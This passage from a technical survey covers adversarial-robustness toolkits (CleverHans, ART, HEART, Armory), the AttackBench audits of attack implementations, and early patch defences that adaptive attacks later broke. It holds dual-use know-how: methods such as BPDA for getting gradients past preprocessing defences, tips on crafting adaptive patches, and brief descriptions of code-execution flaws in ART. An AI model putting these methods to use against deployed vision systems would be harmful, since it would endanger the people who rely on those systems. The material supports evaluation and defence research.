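Here $f$ is zero or negative only when the model misclassifies the image, and $c$ sets the balance between keeping the change small and making the attack succeed. The library tries several values of $c$ to find a suitable one, so the attack is powerful but often much slower than the others.

One attack, SPSA, doesn't need the model's gradients. It moves the image a small distance $s$ both ways along a random direction $v$ and compares the losses:

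$$\hat g=\frac{J(x+sv)-J(x-sv)}{2s}\,v$$

With $s=0.01$ and losses of 1.30 and 1.10, the estimated slope along $v$ is 10. Averaging over many directions gives a rough gradient, much as in PatchBandit's search. Because SPSA estimates the gradient from loss values, it gives CleverHans users at least one check for gradient masking.

The only defence in that version is *adversarial training*, which adds attacked images to the training data. The library trains on the average of the loss on the original image and the loss on its attacked copy:

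$$\tfrac12 J(\theta,x,y)+\tfrac12 J(\theta,x_{\mathrm{adv}},y)$$

Papernot and colleagues ask researchers to report the library's version, the attack and all its settings. Anyone comparing a new result with an older one should use the version that produced the older result. Their sample sentence gives an accuracy of 97.9% under FGSM with $\varepsilon=0.3$, using v2.1.0. Readers can tell from this that the attack took only one step, so PGD might lower the accuracy much further. CleverHans doesn't supply test data or preprocessing, so researchers must describe those as well.

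CleverHans version numbers have the form major.minor.patch. In most software, a bug fix raises only the patch number, but in CleverHans, a fix that changes any benchmark result raises the major number, so that readers know not to compare scores from before and after the fix. For example, if a bug makes PGD stop halfway and fixing it lowers a model's score from 60% to 45%, the fix has to appear in version 3.0.0, not 2.1.1. The developers may not have applied this rule consistently. According to Safety CLI, a later release fixed bugs in PGD's $\varepsilon$ setting and in SPSA's stopping rule. The major number stayed at 3, although either bug could plausibly change a score.

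The latest release of CleverHans, v4.0.0, supports the frameworks JAX, PyTorch and TensorFlow 2, but no longer supports TensorFlow 1. A laboratory at the University of Toronto maintains the library and describes it as under continual development. However, according to a record from April 2025, the code last changed in April 2024, and the developers test it with Python 3.6 and PyTorch 1.7, both long out of date.

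CleverHans offers little for patches, and none of its eleven attacks is specific to detectors. Brown and colleagues put the code for their toaster sticker in its examples folder. The developers emptied that folder when they dropped TensorFlow 1, and the old examples are now in an archived copy of version 3.1.0. The current tutorials cover only FGSM and PGD on two classification datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs.

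### ART's estimators

ART covers more kinds of model and attack than CleverHans, including poisoning and model theft. IBM started the project and moved it to LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation's AI group, in July 2020. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has paid for part of the work.

*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn et al., 2018) describes 18 evasion attacks and support for nine machine learning libraries. Writing every attack for every library could take up to 162 programs. ART avoids this by putting each model in a wrapper, now called an *estimator*, that gives every model the same few functions. The most important are `predict`, which returns the model's outputs, and `loss_gradient`, which returns the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.

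A white-box attack such as PGD then runs like this:

1. The user wraps the trained model in an estimator and states the range of valid pixel values and the shape of the input.
2. The attack passes images and labels to `loss_gradient`. The estimator runs the model forwards and backwards and returns the gradient as a plain array of numbers.
3. The attack changes the pixels, brings them back within the permitted limits, and repeats step 2.
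4. The user passes the finished images to `predict`, and a metric compares the outputs with the true labels.

The attack code never calls PyTorch or TensorFlow directly, so it works on a new type of model once someone writes an estimator for that model. For a detector, the labels are lists of boxes and classes, and the user can choose which parts of its loss to attack.

A black-box attack needs only `predict`. ART can wrap any Python function that returns predictions, and since release 1.8.0 it can also wrap a record of past inputs and outputs, according to the release notes in Safety CLI's *Adversarial-robustness-toolbox*. That would suit an evaluator who has logs from a product but can't run the model.

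A *preprocessor* defence, such as one that blurs or compresses images, attaches to the estimator and changes each image before the model receives it. A trainer defends the model by changing its weights. A third type of defence flags inputs that look like attacks. The metrics that Nicolae and colleagues describe are for classifiers, so a user testing an object detector needs separate code to calculate AP.

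### Gradients through a defence

A preprocessor complicates step 2, because the attacker needs the gradient of the whole system and not just of the model. If $g$ is the defence and $f$ the detector, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x J\big(f(g(x)),y\big)=\Big(\frac{\partial g}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_z J\big(f(z),y\big)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

The first factor describes how the defence's output responds to small changes in its input, and the second is the detector's gradient at the defended image. The first factor is easy to compute for a blur. JPEG compression, however, rounds numbers, and a small change before rounding usually makes no difference afterwards. The first factor is then zero, so the attack has no gradient to follow.

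Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest 0.1. A pixel at 0.52 becomes 0.5, and it still becomes 0.5 if the attacker raises it to 0.53. The measured gradient is zero, but the weakness is still there, because raising the pixel to 0.56 would make it round to 0.6.

*Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation* (BPDA) gets around this. The attacker runs the real defence in the forward pass but replaces it with something smoother when calculating the gradient. The simplest replacement is the identity function, which treats the defence as if it returned its input unchanged:

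$$\nabla_x J\big(f(g(x)),y\big)\approx\nabla_z J\big(f(z),y\big)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

In the example, suppose the detector's objectness score has a gradient of −0.8 at the rounded value of 0.5, so lightening the pixel should lower the score. Two steps of 0.02 take the pixel from 0.52 to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6, and the score falls by about 0.08.

ART has supported both approaches for years. According to Safety CLI, release 1.4.0 added PyTorch and TensorFlow 2 preprocessors that pass accurate gradients back, and release 1.5.0 made the identity approximation the default for preprocessors that aren't tied to a framework, which users can replace with a better one.

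The identity works well only if the defence changes the image slightly. If a defence paints a suspected patch grey, the identity still gives non-zero gradients for the covered pixels, even though small changes to them have no effect. The attack would fail without an error message, and an inattentive user would record the failure as robustness.

### Patch attacks and detectors in ART

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's documentation page for *art.attacks.evasion* lists several patch attacks. AdversarialPatch is based on the toaster sticker and has versions for different frameworks. DPatch and RobustDPatch attack detectors, and AdversarialTexture attacks trackers, which follow one object through a video.

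Support for detectors grew slowly. The table combines the notes already cited with NewReleases' *ART 1.11.0*, Trusted-AI's *Releases* and NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*.

| Release | New support for detectors and trackers | New patch attacks and defences |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4.0 | Faster R-CNN in TensorFlow | Targeted DPatch, ShapeShifter |
| 1.5.0 | | RobustDPatch |
| 1.6.0 | | AdversarialPatch in PyTorch |
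| 1.8.0 | All detectors in PyTorch's torchvision library; the GOTURN tracker | |
| 1.11.0 (2022) | YOLOv3 | De-randomised smoothing, a certified defence |
| 1.13.0 | Faster R-CNN in TensorFlow 2 | |
| 1.14.0 | Training of PyTorch detectors | |
| 1.15.0 | DETR | |
| 1.16.0 | | ObjectSeeker, smoothed vision transformers |
| 1.20.0 (2025) | YOLOv8 and later | |

The attacks' default settings can mislead a new user. RobustDPatch can crop, rotate and brighten images during optimisation, but all three options are off by default, and the patch stays in the top left corner. Unless the user changes these settings, the attack produces a patch for a single view, which lacks the robustness that the attack's name suggests.

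RobustDPatch also has a default step size of 5, which is small for images with pixel values from 0 to 255. On images scaled from 0 to 1, each step is five times the whole range, so a pixel jumps straight to black or white.

By default, AdversarialPatch runs as a targeted attack, which pushes the model towards whatever labels the user supplies. The documentation describes those labels as the true ones. A user who follows the documentation and keeps the default would optimise a patch that helps the model, so accuracy would stay high and the model would look robust.

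ART's version numbers don't follow the CleverHans rule. Release 1.6.1 fixed a bug that made DPatch calculate every gradient on images with the starting patch instead of the updated one. The fix could change any score measured with DPatch, yet only the last number went up. Release 1.5.0 changed PGD to keep successful results from every random restart instead of only the best one. If one restart fools the model on images A and B and another fools it on C, the old code counted two successes and the new code counts three. Anyone comparing ART results therefore has to check the full version number and the release notes.

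### A benchmark from start to finish

Suppose a team wants to know whether JPEG compression protects a person detector from patches. It has 500 labelled street photographs and sets aside 200 for testing. The team could run the evaluation with ART as follows.

1. **Wrap the detector.** Create an estimator with the right pixel range, and check that its boxes match those of the original model.
2. **Measure clean AP.** Run the estimator on the 200 test photographs and compare its boxes with the human labels.
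3. **Generate a patch.** Optimise it on the other 300 photographs only, with random positions, sizes and rotations, and check that the attacker's loss improves.
4. **Apply the patch to the test photographs.** Measure AP again. Then put a plain grey square of the same size in the same places and measure AP a third time.
5. **Add the defence.** Create a second estimator that includes JPEG compression. Measure its AP on the clean photographs, with the grey square and with the patch from step 3.
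6. **Attack the model and the defence together.** Optimise a new patch on the second estimator, using BPDA to pass gradients through the compression, and measure AP on the test photographs.
7. **Try other attacks.** Use more steps, several random starts and an attack that doesn't need gradients, and report the lowest AP.

The results might look like this invented set.

| Test photographs | Detector alone | Detector with JPEG |
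|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60 | 56 |
| Grey square | 54 | 50 |
| Patch made on the detector alone | 18 | 45 |
| Patch made on the detector with JPEG | not tested | 22 |

A team that stopped at step 5 would report that compression raises AP under attack from 18 to 45, recovering 64% of the AP lost to the patch. In step 6, AP under attack falls to 22, so the defence's real benefit in this example is at most 4 points. The defence also lowers AP on clean photographs by 4 points.

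It is "at most" because each attack gives only an upper limit on robustness. If $\mathrm{AP}_k$ is the score under the $k$-th attack, and $\mathrm{AP}_{\mathrm{worst}}$ the score under the best attack the threat model allows, then

$$\mathrm{AP}_{\mathrm{worst}}\le\min_k \mathrm{AP}_k$$

Running another attack can lower the right-hand side but never raise it, so a team that wants a high score has an incentive to stop testing early.

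HEART's *Overview*, a guide to making and testing patches, gives several ways to test whether an attack is broken. One is to check that the gradients aren't zero. Another is to remove all limits on the attack and run it on a single image, where it should eventually succeed against any model. If it doesn't, the attack is probably broken.

A third check compares two attacks on the defended detector. A patch made on that detector should lower its AP more than a patch transferred from the undefended one, and in the example it did (to 22, against 45). If it had left an AP of 50, the attack in step 6 would have done worse than one designed without knowledge of the defence, which would suggest gradient masking or a bug.

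The guide also recommends blurring or masking the area under the patch, for the same reason as the grey square in step 4. It also gives a simple example of an adaptive attack. If a defence rejects every output with a confidence below 0.8, the attacker adds a condition that the wrong output's confidence must exceed 0.8.

### HEART's drone tutorial

HEART, the Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, is a smaller library that IBM Research built on ART for engineers who test AI for the US Department of Defense. It offers a selection of ART's attacks and defences, adds mAP as a metric, and follows a common set of interfaces called MAITE so it works with the department's other testing tools. In its main tutorial, a fictional engineer tests an object detector for drones. The tutorial is a useful introduction to the software, but its benchmark ends at step 5.

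Amelia wraps DETR and runs it on five aerial photographs. The "ground truth" consists of the detector's own boxes with a confidence above 0.9, so its predictions are bound to match them. HEART's *DoD Tutorial* gives the clean mAP as 1, or 100 on the scale used here, and treats this as confirmation that the detector performs properly, but the score can't reveal any object the detector missed. It does provide a baseline for measuring how much an attack changes the output.

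The attack is PGD with a limit of $\varepsilon=0.03$, but Amelia runs it for only one step of 0.01, so no pixel can change by more than a third of the permitted amount. Even so, mAP falls from 100 to 8.5. She then adds JPEG compression at quality 25 out of 100, and mAP rises to 27.4.

HEART generates the attacked images for both figures on the undefended detector, so the improvement shows how well compression removes a faint change that wasn't designed to survive it. A change of 0.01 is about 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, which heavy compression easily rounds away. HEART's developers acknowledge that attacking the full model would be better, but explain that gradients don't pass back through the compression. BPDA was designed for this problem, but the tutorial doesn't use it. More attack steps would probably also lower both scores.

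Five photographs are too few for a reliable estimate. HEART's *Patch Attack* lists two runs of PGD on one image classifier. Accuracy fell by 15 points with 50 images and by 6 points with 100. Different settings might explain part of the gap, but the gap shows how much results can vary even with ten times as many images as Amelia used. The runs took over five seconds per image on an ordinary processor, which helps explain why a tutorial would use so few images.

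The tutorial then presents a patch as an adaptive attack. The choice of a patch does use knowledge of the defence, since compression has little effect on a strong pattern in one place. But Amelia optimises the patch on the undefended detector, for 50 steps on one image, and has no separate test image. The patch is a circle up to 50 pixels wide in an 800 by 800 pixel image, about 0.3% of the area.

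Judging by eye, she concludes from some missing boxes that the patch worked. The published code doesn't support that conclusion, because it never runs either detector on the patched image after generating the patch. The boxes it draws on that image are the ones the undefended detector found in the clean image. The test therefore can't establish whether the patch beats the defence, though it may well do so.

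According to Safety CLI, HEART's release notes describe a patch attack taken from ART's RobustDPatch as black-box, although RobustDPatch uses the detector's gradients. A team that relied on the label might wrongly think it had tested a black-box threat model. HEART is still under development, and its *Object Detection How-To Guides* had reached version 0.7.0 by July 2026.

### GARD and Armory

DARPA supported ART through its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme, which paid for new defences and tools to test them. GARD's test bed, Armory, runs an evaluation from one configuration file that specifies the dataset, model, attack, defence and metric. Armory uses ART for many of its attacks. It can run the evaluation in a container, a packaged copy of the software and everything it depends on, so that another group can repeat the test with the same versions.

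Armory's configuration file takes the CleverHans reporting rules further, because a researcher can publish the file itself instead of describing the settings in a sentence. The file can select an existing attack but can't make it adapt to a new defence, which may need a new attack that someone has to write. An evaluation can also be weak even if Armory reproduces it exactly.

### ART's current state and its security flaws

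The latest release of ART is 1.20.1, from 7 July 2025, according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page, which also shows about 27,700 downloads in a recent 30-day period. As of June 2026, OpenTrain listed the last code change as 12 December 2025. The library is still widely used, but development has slowed since 2020 and 2021, when new releases added detectors and patch attacks every few months.

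On 12 May 2026, NIST published the first of three reports of serious security flaws in ART. The flaws affect versions up to and including 1.20.1 and are in ART's component for Kubeflow, a system that runs machine learning jobs on clusters of computers.

NIST's *CVE-2026-31228 Detail* (2026) describes a function that takes the names of a loss function and an optimiser as text and passes them to `eval`, a Python command that runs text as code. An attacker who controls the text can run any program on the machine. Debian's *CVE-2026-31230* describes the same mistake in the settings for pixel range and input shape. PyTorch model files can contain hidden code, and Debian's *CVE-2026-31229* describes a third flaw, in which the ART component loads these files without the option that restricts them to model weights.

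releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists all three flaws with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. Red Hat's *Bug 2476522 (CVE-2026-31228)* (2026) still named no fixed version of ART for the first of them in late June.

People who only import ART's attacks into their own programs don't run the Kubeflow scripts. The model-loading flaw matters most to evaluators, because they often test models from outside suppliers. If they use the affected component, a malicious model file could give an attacker control of the computer before the robustness test begins.

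## AttackBench: are the toolkits' attacks strong enough?

A toolkit's attack can run without an error message and still miss weaknesses that a better attack would find. Two studies that share several authors have looked for this problem. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) examined why such attacks fail and found the same flaw in four popular libraries.

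### One budget for every attack

The 102 implementations come from the attacks' inventors and from six libraries: CleverHans, ART, Foolbox, Torchattacks, DeepRobust and AdvLib (Adversarial Library). Foolbox supports PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, while Torchattacks supports only PyTorch. Two of AttackBench's authors wrote AdvLib.

AttackBench tests attacks on nine image classifiers, five for CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs) and four for ImageNet. Two have no defence, and most of the others use adversarial training. The paper and the AttackBench website both report 815 experiments, but the paper's figures for the two datasets, 510 and 140, add up to 650.

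AttackBench allows each attack up to 2,000 passes through the model per image. A prediction uses one pass and a gradient uses another, so a simple attack can take 1,000 steps. AttackBench puts the model in a wrapper that counts the passes. Once the attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can keep running but can't improve. The wrapper also saves the best adversarial image found so far.

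AttackBench runs each attack that works within a fixed limit $\varepsilon$, such as PGD, at up to ten values of $\varepsilon$ to compare it with attacks that search for the smallest change. It doubles $\varepsilon$ after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one value at which the attack succeeds and one at which it fails, then narrows the range between them. The runs share the 2,000 passes.

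### The optimality score

For each image, AttackBench records the smallest change that attack $a$ used to fool the model. The model's *robust accuracy* $\rho_a(\varepsilon)$ is the share of images it still classifies correctly when the attack may change them by up to $\varepsilon$. This share falls as $\varepsilon$ grows, and it falls at smaller $\varepsilon$ under a stronger attack.

AttackBench then builds an imaginary best attack by taking, for each image, the smallest change that any implementation found. Its curve $\rho_*$ is the lower envelope of all the others, and $\varepsilon_0$ is the point where it reaches zero. With $\rho$ as the accuracy on unchanged images, the score is

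$$\xi_a=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-\int_0^{\varepsilon_0}\rho_a(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-\int_0^{\varepsilon_0}\rho_*(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}$$

An attack that never works leaves a flat curve with area $\rho\,\varepsilon_0$. The numerator is the part of that area the attack removes, and the denominator is the part the best attack removes. The score is therefore 0 for an attack that never works and 1 for one that matches the envelope. The attack's *global optimality* is its average score over the models.

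Suppose that a model classifies four images correctly, and that two attacks need these changes to fool it.

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Best of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

The envelope reaches zero at $\varepsilon_0=4$, so the flat area is 4. Each image adds a quarter of its distance to the area under a curve, with distances capped at 4. The areas are 2.5 for A, 2.75 for B and 2.25 for the envelope. A therefore scores $1.5/1.75=0.86$ and B scores $1.25/1.75=0.71$. Both attacks fool two images at a limit of 2 and three at a limit of 3, so a test at either limit alone would rate them equal.

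The score depends on which attacks are in the pool. If a new attack fooled the model on image 2 with a change of 1, A's score would drop to 75%. A score of 100% means an attack is as good as the best found so far, which may still be far from the best possible.

### The same attack in different libraries

A few attacks lead the ranking. On CIFAR-10 under the maximum norm, the original code for APGD scored 97.5% and a targeted variant scored 97.6%, compared with 62.9% for the one-step FGSM. APGD is a version of PGD that halves its step size when the loss stops improving (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, *Less Is More?*). Two other attacks, σ-zero and DDN, came first under other norms. Both share authors with AttackBench, but the code is public, so others can check the ranking. No attack reached 100%, so a combination of attacks finds smaller changes than any single attack.

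FGSM scored almost the same in every library, since its single step leaves little room for differences. The scores for PGD and APGD varied more. The table gives them in percent for two CIFAR-10 models under the maximum norm.

| Code | PGD, undefended model | PGD, adversarially trained model | APGD, undefended model | APGD, adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 99.0 | 98.4 |
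| AdvLib | 96.9 | 95.9 | 97.9 | 98.7 |
| Foolbox | 95.4 | 94.6 | – | – |
| Torchattacks | 88.6 | 97.8 | failed | failed |
| DeepRobust | 86.0 | 97.9 | – | – |
| ART | 77.4 | 96.8 | 93.2 | 63.5 |

ART's PGD was the weakest on the undefended model but did slightly better than AdvLib's on the adversarially trained one. ART's APGD, by contrast, did much worse on the adversarially trained model, where a weak attack is more likely to mislead an evaluator.

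ART's APGD did worst under the $L_1$ norm (the sum of the pixel changes), where its global optimality on CIFAR-10 was 26%, compared with 90.9% for the original code. In their 2025 summary, Cinà and colleagues attribute the 90.9% to AdvLib, but the full paper gives it for the original code. AdvLib's scores on the five models average about 81%.

Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to random restarts. ART's APGD starts from five random points by default, while the other two versions start from one. Suppose the search has a budget of 2,000 passes, enough for 200 at each of its ten limits. Five full runs at one limit would use 1,000 passes, so the budget would run out after two limits. ART's version fooled the models on 98.8% of images, but often with a much larger change than necessary because the search ended before it reached the smaller limits.

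The 26% therefore reflects a default setting under a tight budget. An evaluator who fixes $\varepsilon$ and lets all five restarts finish would avoid this problem. The extra restarts may not help much, since Melis and colleagues found that starting from a random point typically changed the success rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. Cinà and colleagues don't name the library versions they tested, so ART users would have to check the number of restarts in their own copy.

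On ImageNet, the original APGD code was much weaker than AdvLib's version, scoring 39.1% under the maximum norm compared with 97%. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the two versions maximise different losses. The original uses *cross-entropy*, which depends on the probability of the correct class, while AdvLib uses the *difference of logits ratio* (DLR), which compares the model's raw class scores and rescales the result. They didn't test the loss separately, and on CIFAR-10 the original did slightly better than AdvLib, so the loss may not explain the whole gap.

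The Torchattacks version of APGD failed when it received images in batches of 128. On the undefended model, it made about one prediction per image and computed no gradients, so its 5.2% success rate can only come from images the model already misclassified. When Cinà and colleagues gave it one image at a time, it scored about 98.5%, among the best. The failed run should have scored 0 under the formula, but their tables list 66%. Scores for implementations that often fail are therefore unreliable. ART's $L_1$ result is less doubtful in this respect because that attack nearly always succeeded.

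AutoAttack scores from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) are not directly comparable with scores from the original code, because ART's default version runs a different set of attacks. The original AutoAttack, a standard test of robustness, runs four attacks in order: APGD with cross-entropy, targeted APGD, FAB, and Square, which needs no gradients. According to ART's documentation, its default version combines PGD, two untargeted versions of APGD, DeepFool and Square. Melis and colleagues found that targeted APGD, which ART's default omits, typically raised the success rate by one to three points on robust models. Square added almost nothing on those models, but it raised the success rate from 75.6% to 86.5% on a model that masks its gradients.

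### Successes that the code throws away

Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6 returns the last image the attack produced, even if an earlier one fooled the model and the last one doesn't. Suppose the correct class's score minus the highest wrong class's score is 0.20, 0.05, −0.10 and 0.15 after steps one to four. The model is wrong at the third step, but the code returns the image from the fourth, so the evaluator records the model as robust on the original image.

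ART's change to PGD in release 1.5.0 affected only how it combined restarts. Within each restart, version 1.11.0 still returned the last image rather than the best one. AttackBench's wrapper saves the best image, so its scores don't reflect this flaw, but someone who calls one of these versions directly can still get the wrong result.

The flaw matters little when the loss improves steadily, because the last image is then usually the best, but it matters more when a defence makes the loss fluctuate. Pintor and colleagues repeated the original evaluations of seven defences on 100 images each, and the flaw affected two, both with noisy gradients. One was *k-winners-take-all*, a network that keeps only the largest outputs of each layer. For 23% of images, the attack had found an adversarial example and discarded it. Fixing this alone would have lowered the defence's robust accuracy from 67%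 to about 44%. The other defence randomly transforms each image, and the flaw affected 33% of images.

The study describes five other ways in which an attack can fail: the gradients are missing, the gradients are too noisy, the attack stops too early, it targets a model without the defence, or it gets stuck where no adversarial example is in reach. Each has an automatic check. To find attacks that stop too early, for example, Pintor and colleagues record the lowest loss so far, $\hat L$, at each of the $n$ steps (their attacks minimise the loss) and calculate

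$$D=\frac{\big|\hat L^{(n)}-\hat L^{(n-10)}\big|}{\max_i\hat L^{(i)}-\min_i\hat L^{(i)}}$$

If the loss fell from 2.0 to 0.5 overall, and from 0.8 to 0.5 in the last ten steps, then $D=0.2$. The check flags any value of at least 0.01, so this attack needs more steps.

They then fixed any problems the checks revealed and attacked each defence again. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, including for APGD with each loss.

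| Defence | Original evaluation | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | After the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| k-winners-take-all | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 |
| Random transformations | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detector based on local changes | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 |
| JPEG compression | 74 | 51 | 70 | 1 |
| Deep neural rejection | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 |

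The last-image flaw did not cause most of these drops. The ensemble scored 48% because PGD ran for only ten steps, and its score fell to zero with 100 steps. Ten steps is also the default for APGD in the torchattacks source code. JPEG compression, which the researchers combined with another layer that distorts gradients, looked robust because the original attack targeted the undefended model. BPDA and a stronger attack removed almost all of that robustness. Neither loss was reliably better. Against distillation, APGD failed with cross-entropy and succeeded completely with DLR, but against the detector DLR was far worse.

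The checks found no problem in the evaluations of an undefended model (0% robust accuracy) and an adversarially trained one (48%), but they raised a warning for all six recent robust models that Pintor and colleagues tested with APGD. The attack failed on some images even with no limit on how much it could change them. It was therefore inadequate, but this doesn't show how much lower the models' true robustness is than the measured figure.

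The k-winners-take-all result also shows a weakness in AttackBench, which includes a model with this defence. AttackBench runs every attack with its default settings and adapts none to a particular defence, so its envelope can be well above the true worst case. Under the maximum norm, AdvLib's APGD scored 95.8% on the k-winners-take-all model, close to the envelope. But in Pintor and colleagues' tests, APGD left the defence with a robust accuracy of 28% or 35%, while an attack that averaged out the noise left 9%.

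### What the audits leave out

The version of AttackBench that Cinà and colleagues published at the AI conference AAAI in 2025 covers only gradient-based attacks on image classifiers, and none of its 20 attacks is a patch attack. The nearest equivalent is its test under the $L_0$ norm, which limits how many values change but not by how much. Unlike a patch, those changes can be scattered across the image, and no implementation in that test came from ART or CleverHans. The torchattacks documentation lists no patch attack. Zheng and colleagues' 2025 benchmark compares many kinds of patch, but it doesn't show whether two libraries' versions of the same patch attack are equally strong.

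*AttackBenchLib* (Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues) offers the benchmark as a Python package, but it requires a model that returns one score per class, whereas a detector returns a list of boxes. The optimality score would also need a new horizontal axis for patch attacks, since a patch's pixels may take any value. Patch area could replace $\varepsilon$, with average precision (AP) in place of accuracy.

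Pintor and colleagues' checks would be easier to adapt because they examine the optimisation itself. The group has already used them on audio and on a Windows malware detector, where the attack had discarded successful results for 12% of files. A patch attack could easily have the same flaw. Its loss is computed on a random sample of images and views, so it fluctuates from step to step, and the last patch may not be the best. An evaluator can guard against this by saving the patch at intervals and choosing the one that works best on photographs not used in the final test.

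## Local gradient smoothing and the attack that adapted to it

Two of the earliest defences against patches, both from 2018, clean up an image before a classifier processes it. Both did well against existing patches but failed in 2020, when other researchers optimised new patches with the defences in place.

### Damping sharp changes

Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, started from the observation that patches contain many abrupt changes from one pixel to the next. The "gradient" in the name isn't the gradient of a model's loss. It measures how quickly brightness changes across the image, and its size at the point $(a,b)$ is

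$$\|\nabla x(a,b)\|=\sqrt{\Big(\frac{\partial x}{\partial a}\Big)^2+\Big(\frac{\partial x}{\partial b}\Big)^2}$$

Local gradient smoothing (LGS) then works as follows.

1. Calculate this size at every pixel and rescale the results so that the smallest in the image is 0 and the largest is 1. Call the rescaled map $g(x)$.
2. Divide the map into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels, and set $g$ to zero in every block whose average is 0.1 or less.
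3. Darken the pixels in the remaining blocks:

$$T(x)=x\odot\big(1-\lambda\,g(x)\big)$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the smoothing, and LGS caps $\lambda g(x)$ at 1. With $\lambda=2.3$, a patch pixel with $g=0.5$ gives a product of 1.15, which LGS caps at 1, so the pixel turns black. A pixel in the same block with $g=0.1$ keeps 77% of its value. The block average protects ordinary outlines. If an edge crosses a plain block, so that 15 of its 225 pixels have $g=0.6$ and the rest have 0, the average is only 0.04 and LGS leaves the block unchanged. Natural textures can still exceed a fixed threshold, and *Jujutsu* (2021) criticises such defences for flagging many harmless images.

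Naseer and colleagues tested LGS mainly against *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018), an attack that optimises each patch for one image and one position. The patch can cover as little as 2% of the image and does not cover the main object. Naseer and colleagues placed the patches near the borders of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and measured the accuracy of Inception v3, a standard classifier. The table gives accuracy in percent.

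| Defence | No patch | Patch on 2% of image | 3% | 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 11.0 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| LGS ($\lambda=2.3$) | 71.1 | 70.9 | 69.8 | 69.4 |
| Digital watermarking | 52.8 | 67.7 | 66.2 | 64.6 |
| Median filter | 70.6 | 63.9 | 62.2 | 59.8 |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 70.0 | 45.0 | 33.7 | 22.0 |

LGS removed nearly all of the attack's effect but lowered accuracy on clean images by about 4.5 points. In a second test, where a toaster patch had fooled the model on all 1,000 images, LGS restored accuracy to 90.5%.

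### Masking what dominates the decision

The other defence, digital watermarking, comes from *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking* (Hayes, 2018), which compares removing a patch to removing a watermark from a photograph. The defence first computes a *saliency map*, which uses the classifier's gradients to estimate how much each pixel influences the predicted class. Influential pixels are usually spread thinly over a natural photograph, but a patch produces a dense cluster of them. The defence selects the pixels above a threshold, fills small holes, discards small regions and blanks out the regions that remain.

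On 400 ImageNet images, local gradient smoothing undid 98.0% of successful LaVAN attacks that covered 2% of the image and made the VGG-19 classifier predict a chosen class with 90% confidence. When the attacks covered 10% of the image, it undid 67.2%. It undid only 63.0% of the weaker attacks that stopped as soon as the label changed, because these leave a fainter cluster.

The defence also blanks out part of a clean image, often the object itself. Hayes reported a fall in clean accuracy from 74.2% to 65.4%, and the loss was larger in Naseer and colleagues' test. That explains why one row of the table above shows higher accuracy with a patch than without one. The attack in that row was also far from the worst case, because an attacker who can put anything in the patch could fill it with the original pixels, which would bring accuracy down from 67.7% to 52.8%.

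Hayes tested an attacker who knew about the defence but not its thresholds. This attacker still changed 2% of the pixels but scattered them so that they formed no dense cluster. The defence undid 91.2% of attacks when the pixels were confined to 5% of the image, 29.9% when they were confined to a quarter of it, and 4.6% when they could be anywhere. Hayes concluded from the 5% result that an attacker confined to a small region could not get past the defence.

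### The attack of 2020

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, got past both defences with a small square patch in a corner of the image. They used the same classifiers as the original studies and an iterated form of FGSM that is nearly identical to PGD. They first made patches against the undefended classifier and roughly reproduced the published results. Then they made new patches with the defence included in the optimisation. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent.

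| Defence | Patch made | 42 × 42 pixels | 52 × 52 | 60 × 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGS | without the defence | 78 | 75 | 71 |
| LGS | with the defence | 14 | 5 | 3 |
| Digital watermarking | without the defence | 56 | 49 | 45 |
| Digital watermarking | with the defence | 13 | 8 | 5 |

To attack the digital watermarking defence, they used BPDA with the identity function as the stand-in for the defence. The identity can mislead an attack on a defence that blanks out pixels, but this attack worked, probably because the mask shifts as the patch changes, so some updates produce a patch that the mask no longer covers.

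Naseer and colleagues had already tried BPDA on LGS. They reported an attack success rate of 18%, compared with 73% against JPEG compression and 88% with no defence, and explained that LGS leaves the attacker little to work with inside the patch. But they had also used the identity, which is a poor match for LGS. In a simplified example, a pixel at 0.80 has a fixed neighbour at 0.50, and $g$ is just the difference between them. With $\lambda=2.3$, the classifier receives

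$$0.80\times(1-2.3\times0.30)=0.248$$

Suppose the attacker wants the classifier to receive a brighter pixel. The identity has a slope of +1, so the attack raises the pixel to 0.82. That sharpens the contrast, LGS darkens the pixel more, and the result is 0.216. The true slope is

$$\frac{dT}{dx}=1-\lambda g-\lambda x\frac{dg}{dx}=1-0.69-1.84=-1.53$$

so the attacker should lower the pixel. At 0.78, the classifier receives 0.278.

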